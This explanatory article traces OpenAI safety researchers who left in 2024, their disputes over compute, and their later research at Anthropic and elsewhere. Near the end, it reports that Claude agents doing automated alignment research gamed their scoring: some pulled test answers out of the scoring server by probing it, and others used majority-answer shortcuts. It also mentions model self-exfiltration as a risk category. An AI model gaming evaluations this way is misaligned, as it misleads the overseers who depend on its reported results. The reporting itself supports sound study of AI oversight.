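# Where OpenAI's departing safety researchers went after 2024

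## OpenAI's safety teams and who left them in 2024

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, has a founding charter that commits it to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a way that benefits all of humanity. The charter defines AGI as autonomous systems able to do most economically valuable work. Some researchers fear that such systems could escape human control, and OpenAI has employed people to work on that danger since it began. A large share of them left in 2024. The two leaders of its best-known safety team resigned on the same day in May, and OpenAI closed the team that week. By late August, nearly half of the staff who worked on the long-term risks of AI had left, according to a former employee's estimate. Several more left in the autumn.

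The public record names about two dozen of these people. News reports tend to describe all their work as "safety", but their jobs were quite different. Some safety researchers check whether ChatGPT will help write malware, and others study how to supervise AI systems smarter than the people who built them. Most of the alarm in 2024 was about the second kind of work.

### AGI safety and product safety

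In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) describes AGI safety as the search for ways to keep a future AGI system from posing catastrophic or even existential danger. Product safety deals with the models people use now. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, a short news item, lists protecting users' privacy and stopping models from stating falsehoods as typical product safety tasks.

The two kinds of work also face different technical problems. Developers make today's chatbots behave largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they preferred. This only works if those people can tell a good answer from a bad one. They can usually spot a rude reply or a wrong date, but they may miss errors in a long program written by a system that is better at programming than any human. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*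 (2023) stated that humans will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than they are, so current techniques will not scale to those systems. Research on this problem belongs to alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend.

Safety work on present models overlaps with safety work on AGI. Goldman points out that some of the most effective ways of stopping present models from producing racist text or instructions for bioweapons came from people who were mainly worried about AGI. Not everyone agreed that the long-term problem deserved so much attention. Goldman cites the prominent AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, who in 2024 thought that AGI was decades away and that talk of a threat to humanity was overblown.

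### The teams at the start of 2024

OpenAI had three safety teams in December 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023). Safety Systems handled the current models. Preparedness evaluated the most powerful models while OpenAI was still developing them. Superalignment worked on future systems that would be more capable than people. A policy research group was separate from all three.

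OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a cofounder, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Most of the existing alignment team joined them, according to a post by Leike reported in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The team gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems.

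The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as good as a human one, and run it on vast amounts of computing power so that it could work on aligning still more capable systems. This required a training signal on tasks too hard for people to judge, which the team hoped to get by having AI systems help evaluate other AI systems. It would then search the resulting model automatically for bad behaviour and for troubling features in its internal workings. Finally, the team planned to train some misaligned models on purpose to see whether its methods caught them. By December 2023 it had published a first set of experiments, in which a less powerful model supervised a more powerful one as a stand-in for people supervising a superhuman AI.

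Axios put Superalignment at about 15 to 20 people that month. The team seems to have grown after that, since Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that about 25 members remained in May 2024, after several had left.

The team is also known for OpenAI's accompanying pledge to devote 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. Compute is the processing power of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. The 20% applied only to compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the pledge would have become a smaller share of the company's total as it bought more. Nobody ever decided how to spread the compute over the four years. One of Kahn's sources said the team did not know whether the pledge meant 20% each year, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% for three years with the bulk in the fourth. If the bulk was due in the fourth year, OpenAI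 had not yet broken the pledge when it closed the team, though the closure effectively ended the pledge.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never got close to 20%. It had an ordinary quarterly budget, and when it asked for extra capacity between budget rounds, its superiors routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI answered Kahn's questions. Five sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, but another said it had existed from the start. An undated online summary, *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, puts the allocation at 1–2%, often on the oldest hardware. That figure is secondhand and deserves less weight than the agreement among Kahn's sources that the team got far less than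 20%.

Preparedness was much smaller. In December 2023 it had four people, including its head, Aleksander Madry, who hoped to expand it to 15 to 20. In *Preparedness @ OpenAl*, a talk he gave that month, Madry (2023) said that Safety Systems worried about bad people exploiting OpenAI's systems, Superalignment worried about bad AIs doing bad things to people, and Preparedness worried about "bad people doing bad things with AI". The descriptions of Safety Systems and Preparedness sound almost identical, and the time horizon that Axios used separates the two teams better. Preparedness tried to forecast what the next models would make possible.

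OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the team's working document, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or the severe harm or death of many people. The Preparedness team was to grade each powerful model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would continue developing one only if it scored high or lower. The chief executive would make the day-to-day decisions, and the board could overrule him.

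Autonomy, one of the four areas, fits Madry's short description badly because no bad person needs to be involved. A model reaches the critical grade if, for example, it can copy itself out of OpenAI's computers under the security then in place, or can do AI research with no human help. So part of Preparedness's work was AGI safety by any ordinary definition, even though the team spent its days testing products that were nearly ready for sale. Anyone counting AGI safety staff has to decide whether to include the people who did this work.

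Lilian Weng led Safety Systems, the team nearest to the products. Axios gave it about the same size as Superalignment in December 2023.

The policy researchers worked on rules, institutions and the effects of AI on society, and wrote little or no code for the models. Miles Brundage headed policy research before becoming senior advisor for AGI Readiness, according to Beebom's *OpenAI Exodus Continues*. The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on how prepared the world was for more capable AI, and Quartz reports that it had an economic research sub-team. Rosie Campbell, who worked closely with Brundage, led a group called Policy Frontiers. In her Roots of Progress profile, she described its job as anticipating important but neglected AI policy issues. She had worked on tests for dangerous capabilities, the governance of AI agents and the possible sentience of digital minds.

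Campbell said more about the readiness team in May 2026, when she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said the team's task was to think about the risks of AGI and how to reduce them, and that it was particularly concerned about power being concentrated in a few companies. OpenAI published no headcount for its policy groups.

### The exits, February to November

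William Saunders, a member of Superalignment, left in February 2024. In April, OpenAI reportedly dismissed two more members of the team, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over an alleged leak of information. Aschenbrenner later disputed this, saying the document he had shared with outside researchers contained nothing sensitive. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, and Cullen O'Keefe, a policy researcher, resigned in April.

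Then came May. Sutskever had been on the board that fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff had rebelled, Altman had returned within days, and Sutskever had publicly regretted his part in it. Kahn's sources said he had no role in directing Superalignment after that, which means that Leike had run the team alone for about six months. On Tuesday 14 May 2024 Sutskever announced that he was leaving, and Leike followed within hours with a post that read, in full, "I resigned". Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*, quoted it the next morning. (Kahn places Leike's resignation on the Friday, but that was the day Leike explained it.)

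The two men left on very different terms. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI, and that he was going to work on something that mattered to him personally. Leike explained his departure in a series of posts on 17 May, which were the most direct public criticism of the company yet made by a senior safety researcher. He had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities", as Fortune (2024) quoted him, until they reached a breaking point. He wrote that in recent months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and struggling for compute. Nearly every outlet printed his statement that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

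The summary of CBS News' *OpenAI leader Jan Leike resigns* reports him as saying that "product safety" had taken a back seat. Taken alone, that line is easy to misread, because Leike's complaint about resources concerned research on steering and controlling AI systems much smarter than people. A company could be scrupulous about the safety of its current products and still give that research too few resources.

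Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. In a longer reply, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that OpenAI was willing to delay releases over safety concerns. They also set out a different idea of safety research, which Kahn reads as a shift from theoretical work on making much more powerful models safe towards testing the models under development. If Kahn is right, OpenAI was moving from the kind of work Superalignment did towards the kind Preparedness did.

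After Leike's resignation, OpenAI told the remaining members of Superalignment, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and would reassign them within the company. OpenAI said it would now integrate the work more deeply with its research teams and had begun doing so "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Google and Meta had made a similar argument when they broke up safety or responsibility teams, saying that such work should take place throughout a company rather than in a separate group. Critics answered that only a dedicated team gets resources and a say in decisions. Superalignment's history partly supports the critics, but it also shows that a dedicated team is not enough, since this one had a public mission and a pledge of compute and still could not get the chips. Kahn's sources thought that once Sutskever was gone, the team had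 no one with the standing to argue for its share.

The closure itself removed no one from OpenAI, and the departures that followed over the summer were individual. In late August, Goldman named eight people who had left, including John Schulman, a cofounder who had taken charge of alignment research after Leike. The autumn departures were mostly from the policy side. Brundage announced on 23 October that he would leave that Friday after more than six years (Fortune, 2024), and OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team as he left. Campbell was still at OpenAI a month later. Her farewell message, covered in PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*, was one of the last of the year.

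| Date in 2024 | Who | Team or field at OpenAI | Manner of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | William Saunders | Superalignment | Resigned |
| By mid-May | Ryan Lowe | Alignment research | Left |
| April | Leopold Aschenbrenner | Superalignment | Reportedly dismissed |
| April | Pavel Izmailov | Superalignment | Reportedly dismissed |
| April | Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance research | Resigned |
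| April | Cullen O'Keefe | Policy research | Resigned |
| 14 May | Ilya Sutskever | Superalignment (co-leader), chief scientist | Resigned |
| 14 May | Jan Leike | Superalignment (co-leader) | Resigned |
| Mid-May | About 25 remaining members | Superalignment | Team closed, staff reassigned within OpenAI |
| May | Gretchen Krueger | Policy research | Resigned |
| By early June | Carroll Wainwright | Alignment research | Left |
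| By late August | Steven Bills, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Jeffrey Wu | Alignment research | Resigned |
| By late August | Todor Markov | Preparedness, apparently | Resigned |
| By late August | Yuri Burda, Jonathan Uesato | Team not reported | Resigned |
| Early August | John Schulman | Alignment research (leader), cofounder | Resigned |
| 25 October | Miles Brundage | AGI Readiness (leader) | Resigned, team closed |
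| Mid-November | Richard Ngo | Governance research | Resigned |
| Mid-November | Lilian Weng | Safety Systems (leader) | Resigned |
| Mid-November | Steven Adler | Safety and AGI Readiness | Resigned |
| End of November | Rosie Campbell | Policy Frontiers, AGI Readiness | Resigned after the team closed |

Some of these entries are better supported than others. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Staffers Responsible for Safety Are Jumping Ship* identifies Leike, Aschenbrenner and Saunders as Superalignment members. The only evidence that Markov was on Preparedness is a remark in Madry's talk, where he pointed out a colleague called Todor. Nobody published exact departure dates for most of those who left in the summer, and the end of August is when Goldman's article appeared. Kahn wrote on 21 May that OpenAI had lost at least six safety researchers besides Sutskever and Leike, which matches the six names listed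 before theirs.

The list is almost certainly incomplete. Goldman's article did not mention Krueger or Wainwright, although both had left before it appeared. They were among the former employees who backed a court filing in Musk's lawsuit in April 2025, along with Adler, Ngo and another policy researcher, Girish Sastry. A less prominent researcher who left without posting about it and never signed anything afterwards would be hard to find.

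### What leavers were free to say

Until late May 2024, OpenAI gave departing staff a strong reason to keep quiet by asking them to sign a separation agreement with a non-disparagement clause. According to Kahn, anyone who signed could lose equity they had already earned if they criticised the company in public or even acknowledged that the clause existed. The company had also told staff that they would forfeit their equity if they refused to sign. For many employees, that equity was worth far more than their salary.

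The news site Vox made the terms public the week Superalignment closed. Altman wrote that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and was changing its exit paperwork, and he invited former employees who were worried about what they had signed to contact him. Fortune (2025) reported that Markov, in a declaration attached to the April 2025 filing, accused Altman of lying to employees about the extent of his knowledge of the practice and his involvement in it.

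The clause limits the evidence about why people left. Kokotajlo had declined to sign and could talk, and O'Keefe said publicly that he was under no such obligation. Others who left in the first months of the year may have agreed with what Leike wrote but been unable to say so, or may have left for a better job, and their silence is consistent with either. Kahn's sources on the compute dispute all insisted on anonymity, some because they feared for their equity and some because they still worked at OpenAI.

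### Kokotajlo's count

The claim that OpenAI lost about half of its AGI safety staff comes from one person, Kokotajlo, who joined in 2022 and quit in April 2024 (some later reports wrongly say 2023). In August 2024 he told Goldman that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on issues related to AGI safety were left. He did not think the people who left had acted together: "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up".

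Goldman's article listed ten of those who had left: Sutskever, Leike, Schulman, Markov, Burns, Wu, Kirchner, Bills, Burda and Uesato. A day after publication, Goldman added a reply from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said the company was proud of its record of building "the most capable and safest AI systems", believed in its scientific approach to risk, and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. In the reply, the spokesperson neither disputed Kokotajlo's numbers nor gave any others.

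That silence is slight evidence for the figure, since OpenAI could easily have corrected a badly wrong one. But the estimate is still uncertain. Kokotajlo had left the company four months before he gave it, so he must have learned of the summer's departures from friends and former colleagues. He was also a public critic of OpenAI by then. The week before, he and Saunders had written to a California state senator that the company's objections to an AI safety bill did "not seem in good faith". OpenAI has never published a list of its AGI safety staff that could be used to check his estimate.

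The other figures from that year do not quite match Kokotajlo's. A fall from 30 to 16 means 14 departures, but the table above names 18 people who left between February and August. He must have left some of them out, perhaps because he did not regard their work as AGI safety, or else his 30 was too low. His starting figure is also hard to reconcile with the size of Superalignment. If that team still had 25 members in mid-May, adding its two leaders and the three members who had left earlier gives about 30, which leaves no room for Kokotajlo himself or anyone else in governance. If it had the 15 to 20 people Axios reported in December, there is room for a dozen or so from other teams. The team may have hired in the spring, or some of its members may not have done what Kokotajlo would have called safety work. Either way, "nearly half" is a reasonable description of the losses from the group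 he was counting, though only he knew exactly whom it included.

Kokotajlo's figure counts people who left OpenAI, which is not quite the same as measuring how much safety work ended. He said he had friends there who still worked on AGI safety, and that some former Superalignment members had moved to teams where they could pursue similar projects.

Kokotajlo's count also excludes product safety staff. If the Safety Systems team is included at its December 2023 size of 15 to 20 people, and none of them had left, the same 14 departures come to about three in ten of the combined staff. The true fraction depends on how many people had joined or left that team by August, which OpenAI did not disclose. Reports have not always distinguished between the two groups. When Fortune covered Brundage's exit in October, it gave the estimate as half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff", a larger group than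 the one Kokotajlo had counted.

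## The researchers who joined Anthropic

At least six of the researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 later worked at Anthropic, a rival company in San Francisco that makes the Claude models. They include Jan Leike and John Schulman, who ran OpenAI's alignment research one after the other. Anthropic was a natural place for them to look because its founders had also come from OpenAI. *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024) reports that the founders left because they worried OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety.

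### Leike and Schulman

Leike announced his new job in the last week of May 2024, about two weeks after he resigned. He wrote that he was joining Anthropic "to continue the superalignment mission" and that his new team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research. He also publicly recruited for the team.

All three address the problem of supervising systems much smarter than people. Scalable oversight tries to make the human judges better, for example by having one model criticise another model's answers. Weak-to-strong generalization assumes the judges will make mistakes and looks for training methods that produce a model better than the judgments it learned from. Automated alignment research hands part of the work to AI systems. That was already the core of the plan Leike discussed in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast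 interview from the month OpenAI announced the Superalignment team.

Leike's new role covered the same subject as his old one, and Lazzaro thought the two sounded almost identical. Leike's announcement did not mention how much compute the team would get, though a shortage of compute had been one of his main complaints about OpenAI. He went on to co-lead Anthropic's Alignment Science team.

AI companies were competing for researchers with pay packages of up to $10 million, and Lazzaro also suggested, based on the move, that a company's safety record might start to matter too. That explanation fits Leike well, but Schulman's case is less clear.

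Schulman had spent almost nine years at OpenAI and had co-led the team that turned its language models into ChatGPT. In June 2024 OpenAI said that Schulman, its head of alignment science, would join a committee advising the board on safety. On Monday 5 August he announced that he was joining Anthropic. He said he wanted "to deepen my focus on AI alignment" and return to hands-on technical work (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent*). He also denied that a lack of support had driven him out, writing that "company leaders have been very committed to investing in this area" (NBC DFW).

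Schulman's statement is hard to reconcile with Leike's posts of May, though the two do not strictly contradict each other. Leike was describing the months before he left, and Schulman took charge only afterwards, when OpenAI had good reason to treat its new head of alignment generously. As a cofounder leaving on friendly terms, Schulman also had little to gain from criticising his former colleagues. Still, his statement is the best direct evidence that not everyone who went to Anthropic left because their work was neglected, and it would be wrong to count his departure as a protest resignation.

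Leike publicly replied to the announcement, "Very excited to be working together again!" A biography of Schulman from his time at Anthropic, published by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, lists scalable oversight among his interests and also mentions better written specifications of how a model should behave.

### Tracing the others

The evidence for the other researchers is thinner and comes mostly from author lists and short biographies. These can show that someone worked at Anthropic at a certain time, but rarely when they joined or whether they had another job between OpenAI and Anthropic.

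Todor Markov was a researcher at Anthropic by April 2025 (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). In a declaration he filed that month, he called OpenAI's charter "a smoke screen" that had attracted idealistic staff without restraining the company. He pointed out that a large part of his savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose money if Musk won, which makes his criticism harder to discount as an attack on a competitor.

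A June 2025 paper lists Collin Burns and Leike as Anthropic employees. Burns had left by the following spring. That April, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the US Commerce Department had chosen Burns to direct its AI testing body, CAISI, and had then picked someone else.

Foresight Institute's undated profile *Jan Kirchner* describes Jan Hendrik Kirchner as a researcher at Anthropic working on alignment and model safety. He also wrote a 2026 study with Leike, published on Anthropic's research blog.

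Jonathan Uesato probably went to Anthropic too, but the evidence is indirect. The reference list of *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) names him and Schulman as co-authors of *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). The 2025 paper's lead author, Yanda Chen, and at least two other contributors were on Anthropic's staff in June 2025. However, authorship is weak evidence of employment, since Schulman had left Anthropic three months before the preprint's date of May 2025.

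Pavel Izmailov may have joined Anthropic before any of the others. OpenAI reportedly dismissed him in April 2024, and *Pavel Izmailov*, his entry in the third-party staff directory The Org, lists his move from OpenAI to Anthropic in May. If that is right, he arrived at about the same time as Leike and was probably not following him. The directory is the only dated evidence for his move, and it differs slightly from press reports on when he left OpenAI.

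In *Keynote 6*, a speaker's biography for an academic workshop, Izmailov (2025) says that he contributed to Claude 3.7, a reasoning and coding model, at Anthropic. He lists reasoning first among his interests and alignment last. At OpenAI he had worked on both weak-to-strong generalization and o1, the company's first reasoning model. Although he came to Anthropic from the Superalignment team, some of his work there made models more capable, so it should not all be counted as safety research.

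The later employers of Jeffrey Wu, Steven Bills and Yuri Burda are unclear. Wu signed the same court brief as Markov, and OpenAI said in response that "some of these former employees" now worked at Anthropic. The plural suggests at least one person besides Markov, who could be Wu, but OpenAI gave no names and there were ten other signatories.

| Researcher | Evidence of work at Anthropic | Later move |
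|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Announced the move in late May 2024 | None; published with Anthropic in April 2026 |
| Pavel Izmailov | There from May 2024, according to The Org | New York University from autumn 2025, while keeping a post at Anthropic |
| John Schulman | Announced the move on 5 August 2024 | Mira Murati's startup, February 2025 |
| Todor Markov | There by April 2025 | Not established |
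| Collin Burns | There by June 2025 | Left by April 2026 |
| Jan Hendrik Kirchner | Undated profile; published with Anthropic in April 2026 | Not established |
| Jonathan Uesato | Probable, from a 2025 author list | Not established |
| Jeffrey Wu, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda | Not established | Not established |

In August 2024, Goldman named ten people who had left OpenAI. Five of them certainly worked at Anthropic afterwards, and Uesato probably did. Sutskever went elsewhere, and it is unclear where Wu, Bills and Burda went, so the total is between five and nine. Only Leike and Schulman clearly went straight to Anthropic. Markov, Burns and Kirchner had all left OpenAI by late August 2024 and could have done something else for a few months before joining.

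### The weak-to-strong experiment

The researchers took with them a line of research that began with the Superalignment team's experiments of December 2023. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes these experiments, in which a small, weak AI model stood in for human supervisors and the team measured how well it could train a strong one.

They first trained the weak model on a task with correct answers, then had it label new examples. They trained the strong model, known as the student, on these labels, many of which were wrong. They also trained a copy of the strong model on the correct answers to get a ceiling for how well the student could do.

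The student could learn to copy its teacher, mistakes included. But a strong model has already picked up a great deal from the text it first trained on. If it can write complicated code, it has probably learned something about how to tell whether code does what the user asked. The teacher would then only have to draw out what is already there.

The paper's measure of success is called performance gap recovered, or PGR:

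PGR = (student − weak model) / (ceiling − weak model)

Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of test questions right, the student gets 70%, and the strong model trained on correct answers gets 80%. The student has closed 10 points of the 20-point gap between its teacher and the strong model, so the PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. The PGR is 0 if the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as the model trained on correct answers.

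Burns and colleagues ran the experiment on 22 sets of language questions, on chess puzzles, and on the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward model. A reward model predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and developers use its scores to train a chatbot. On the language questions, GPT-4 with a teacher at about the level of the much older GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap. Changing the training to encourage the student to make confident predictions, even where the teacher disagreed, raised the figure to nearly 80%. In the example above, the student would then get 76% of the questions right.

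The results were much worse on the reward data. This is the paper's most worrying result, because reward modelling is the task closest to how companies align their chatbots. The researchers concluded that ordinary human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models, and they presented their methods as proofs of concept that nobody should rely on yet.

They also admitted that a small model is an imperfect stand-in for a person. GPT-4 had learned from human-written text that included human-level work on tasks like these, but a future model may have no examples of superhuman work to learn from. Future models may also be very good at predicting human errors, which would make them more likely to copy the teacher. Both problems could make the real task look easier in the experiment than it is.

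The paper had twelve authors. Burns, Izmailov, Kirchner and Leike later worked at Anthropic. Sutskever, Aschenbrenner and Wu also left OpenAI in 2024, so seven of the twelve had left within nine months of publication. The other five are not known to have left that year.

### Doing without the teacher

At Anthropic, Burns and Leike worked on an approach that removed the weak teacher. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes Internal Coherence Maximization, a method that has a model label a set of examples itself and then trains the model on those labels, without giving it any correct answers.

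The method has to tell good labels from bad ones without an answer key. It scores a whole set of labels at once, using the formula U = αP − I. P is high when the model can predict each label from all the others, which suggests that the labels express one coherent idea, such as "this solution is mathematically correct". But P would also be high if the model marked every answer "true", because each label would then be perfectly predictable. The formula therefore subtracts I, which counts contradictions. For instance, a set of labels loses points if it marks two different answers to the same sum as correct. The constant α sets how much weight predictability gets.

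The algorithm starts with a few random labels, typically eight, and adds or revises one at a time, fixing contradictions as it goes. Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long. The algorithm keeps any change that raises the score. Early on, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, so that it does not get stuck with a poor first guess.

Wen and colleagues tested this with openly available Llama 3 models. The method matched training on correct answers for common misconceptions and school mathematics. It beat training on crowdworkers' labels for judging which of two chatbot replies was more helpful and harmless. The researchers first thought the results were "too good to be true", and one of them independently reproduced them with separate code. The comparison with crowdworkers is a bit less impressive than it sounds, because only one person labeled each training example.

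One experiment bears directly on superhuman models. The task was to identify which of two blog posts was written by a man and which by a woman. People were right about 60% of the time. The method reached 80% accuracy, as good as training on the true answers. Training on human labels would have taught the model to perform below its ability.

The method can bring out concepts that a model already has, but it cannot discover what a particular person wants when that differs from the model's own idea of what is good. Discovering this is a good part of alignment. When the researchers invented a judge who liked only poems that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem did not include that preference.

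Finally, the team used the method on a commercial model. They built a reward model from 5,000 pairs of answers without human labels and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. A second assistant was trained on Anthropic's own high-quality human labels. The two scored about the same on average, but the unsupervised one was better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. The scores came from a reward model built for Claude 4 Opus, so they measure agreement with Anthropic's existing training standards more than what users would think.

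### Handing the research to Claude

A limited version of the automated alignment researcher that OpenAI planned in 2023 appeared in April 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set copies of Claude to work on the weak-to-strong problem. Kirchner and Leike were two of the five authors. The study took its basic design and one of its baselines from the 2023 paper on that problem. It still called the underlying challenge "the ultimate superalignment problem", nearly two years after OpenAI had closed its Superalignment team.

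The experiment used two small open models from Alibaba, a weak teacher with half a billion parameters and a strong student with four billion. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a set of chat preferences. Their best result was a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each had its own workspace, a forum for sharing findings, and a server that scored its ideas. Each agent started with a vague suggestion, such as looking at the student's internal workings, but had no set steps to follow.

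Within five more days the agents reached a PGR of 0.97. Together they worked for 800 hours and cost about $18,000. Without the starting suggestions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and made much less progress. They still got almost three times the human score, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account for general readers.

The 0.97 score probably overstates how well the agents did. They could submit as many attempts as they liked to the server that held the test answers, and the researchers acknowledge that this let the agents practise on the test. Results on new tasks are a fairer measure. The agents' best method did work beyond the data they had developed it on, scoring 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding. Another leading method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the student worse on coding.

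The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had foreseen. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. On coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some extracted test answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic caught and disqualified such entries. Limiting the number of submissions did not help much, because the agents used them more carefully.

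When the researchers tried one idea on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's summary describes the idea as the agents' most effective method, but the technical account gives its PGR on the chat task as 0.78 and reports another method at 0.93. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how the best method would have done.

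Even so, this was an advance on what the Superalignment team had achieved by the time it closed. The agents beat two specialists on a real research problem, at a cost of $22 an hour. The problem suited them unusually well because a single number measured success, and most alignment questions have no such measure. In August 2026 Anthropic released a follow-up in which Claude trained models to do better on public tests for deception, sycophancy and other common failures.

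Leike continued his research programme at Anthropic, but it soon depended mostly on people from outside the group that left OpenAI in 2024. The 2025 paper had fifteen authors and the 2026 paper had five, and only two on each are known to have come from that group. Jiaxin Wen, the lead author on both, was not part of it.

### Departures from Anthropic and later arrivals

Schulman stayed at Anthropic for only about six months. In February 2025 he left to join a startup founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup*).

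Izmailov became an assistant professor at New York University in the autumn of 2025, but in early 2026 his personal website listed both that job and his job at Anthropic. Someone counting safety researchers by institution could reasonably put him in either place.

Others kept arriving from OpenAI. On 15 January 2026, Field (2026) reported in *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic* that Andrea Vallone had made the move. She had spent three years at OpenAI and founded its Model Policy research team. In her last year there, she led research on how a chatbot should respond to users who become emotionally dependent on it or show signs of mental distress. By then, several families had sued over suicides that followed conversations with chatbots. Her work concerned the safety of current products rather than the control of superhuman systems, but at Anthropic she joined the alignment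 team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*.

Anthropic also hired OpenAI people who had no particular connection with safety. Durk Kingma, another OpenAI cofounder, joined in October 2024. OODA Loop's *Why the OpenAI-to-Anthropic pipeline remains so strong* (2024) quoted him as saying that Anthropic's approach to AI development matched his own beliefs. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, followed in May 2026. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reported that he went to the team that carries out pretraining, the initial training runs that give Claude most of its knowledge. These hires make it harder to attribute every move from OpenAI to Anthropic's reputation for safety, since Anthropic was also a successful company with interesting work.

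### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry over risk. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post quoted in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

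Coxon, who left Anthropic, had worked on pretraining rather than safety. In 2024, Leike had criticised OpenAI's priorities and then joined Anthropic. Coxon thought the competition between companies was the problem, and on that view moving from one to the other does not solve it. He accepted that both companies did real safety work, but said it was not enough given the pressure on them. He thought researchers could see the danger and carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped.

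Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered the next day that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Hubinger stayed at Anthropic even though he agreed with Coxon, who left, that AI might kill everyone. A researcher's decision to stay is therefore not necessarily a sign of confidence.

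Hubinger replied ten months before Superalignment's self-imposed four-year deadline, and said that Anthropic was not clearly on track.

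## Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and an investment fund

In June 2024, a month after resigning from OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI). Lilian Weng, who had led Safety Systems at OpenAI, helped found Thinking Machines Lab in early 2025. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a widely read series of essays about AGI and then started an investment fund. All three had held safety jobs at OpenAI, but it is hard to tell how much of their later work was safety research.

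### SSI's single product

Sutskever's cofounders were Daniel Gross, who had led AI projects at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI. According to the Chinese news article *Ilya新模型要来了？* (机器之心, 2026), SSI had one goal, one product and one roadmap from its first day. The product was to be a safe superintelligence, and the company would sell nothing before that. In its founding statement, SSI promised to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead of them, which it called "scaling in peace".

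The plan can be read as an answer to Leike's complaint about "shiny products", because a company with no products has no customers competing with its researchers for chips. SSI still needed investors, and it raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion and another $2 billion the following spring at a valuation of $32 billion.

SSI may have raised more than the total of those two rounds. 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), another Chinese report, cites the data company PitchBook for a total of $7 billion before SSI's deal with the chipmaker Nvidia in July 2026. If PitchBook is right, SSI raised about $4 billion without announcing it. Nvidia agreed to make a large investment in SSI. The companies did not publish the financial terms, but several newspapers put the investment at $5 billion. SSI expected its computing power to grow tenfold within a year.

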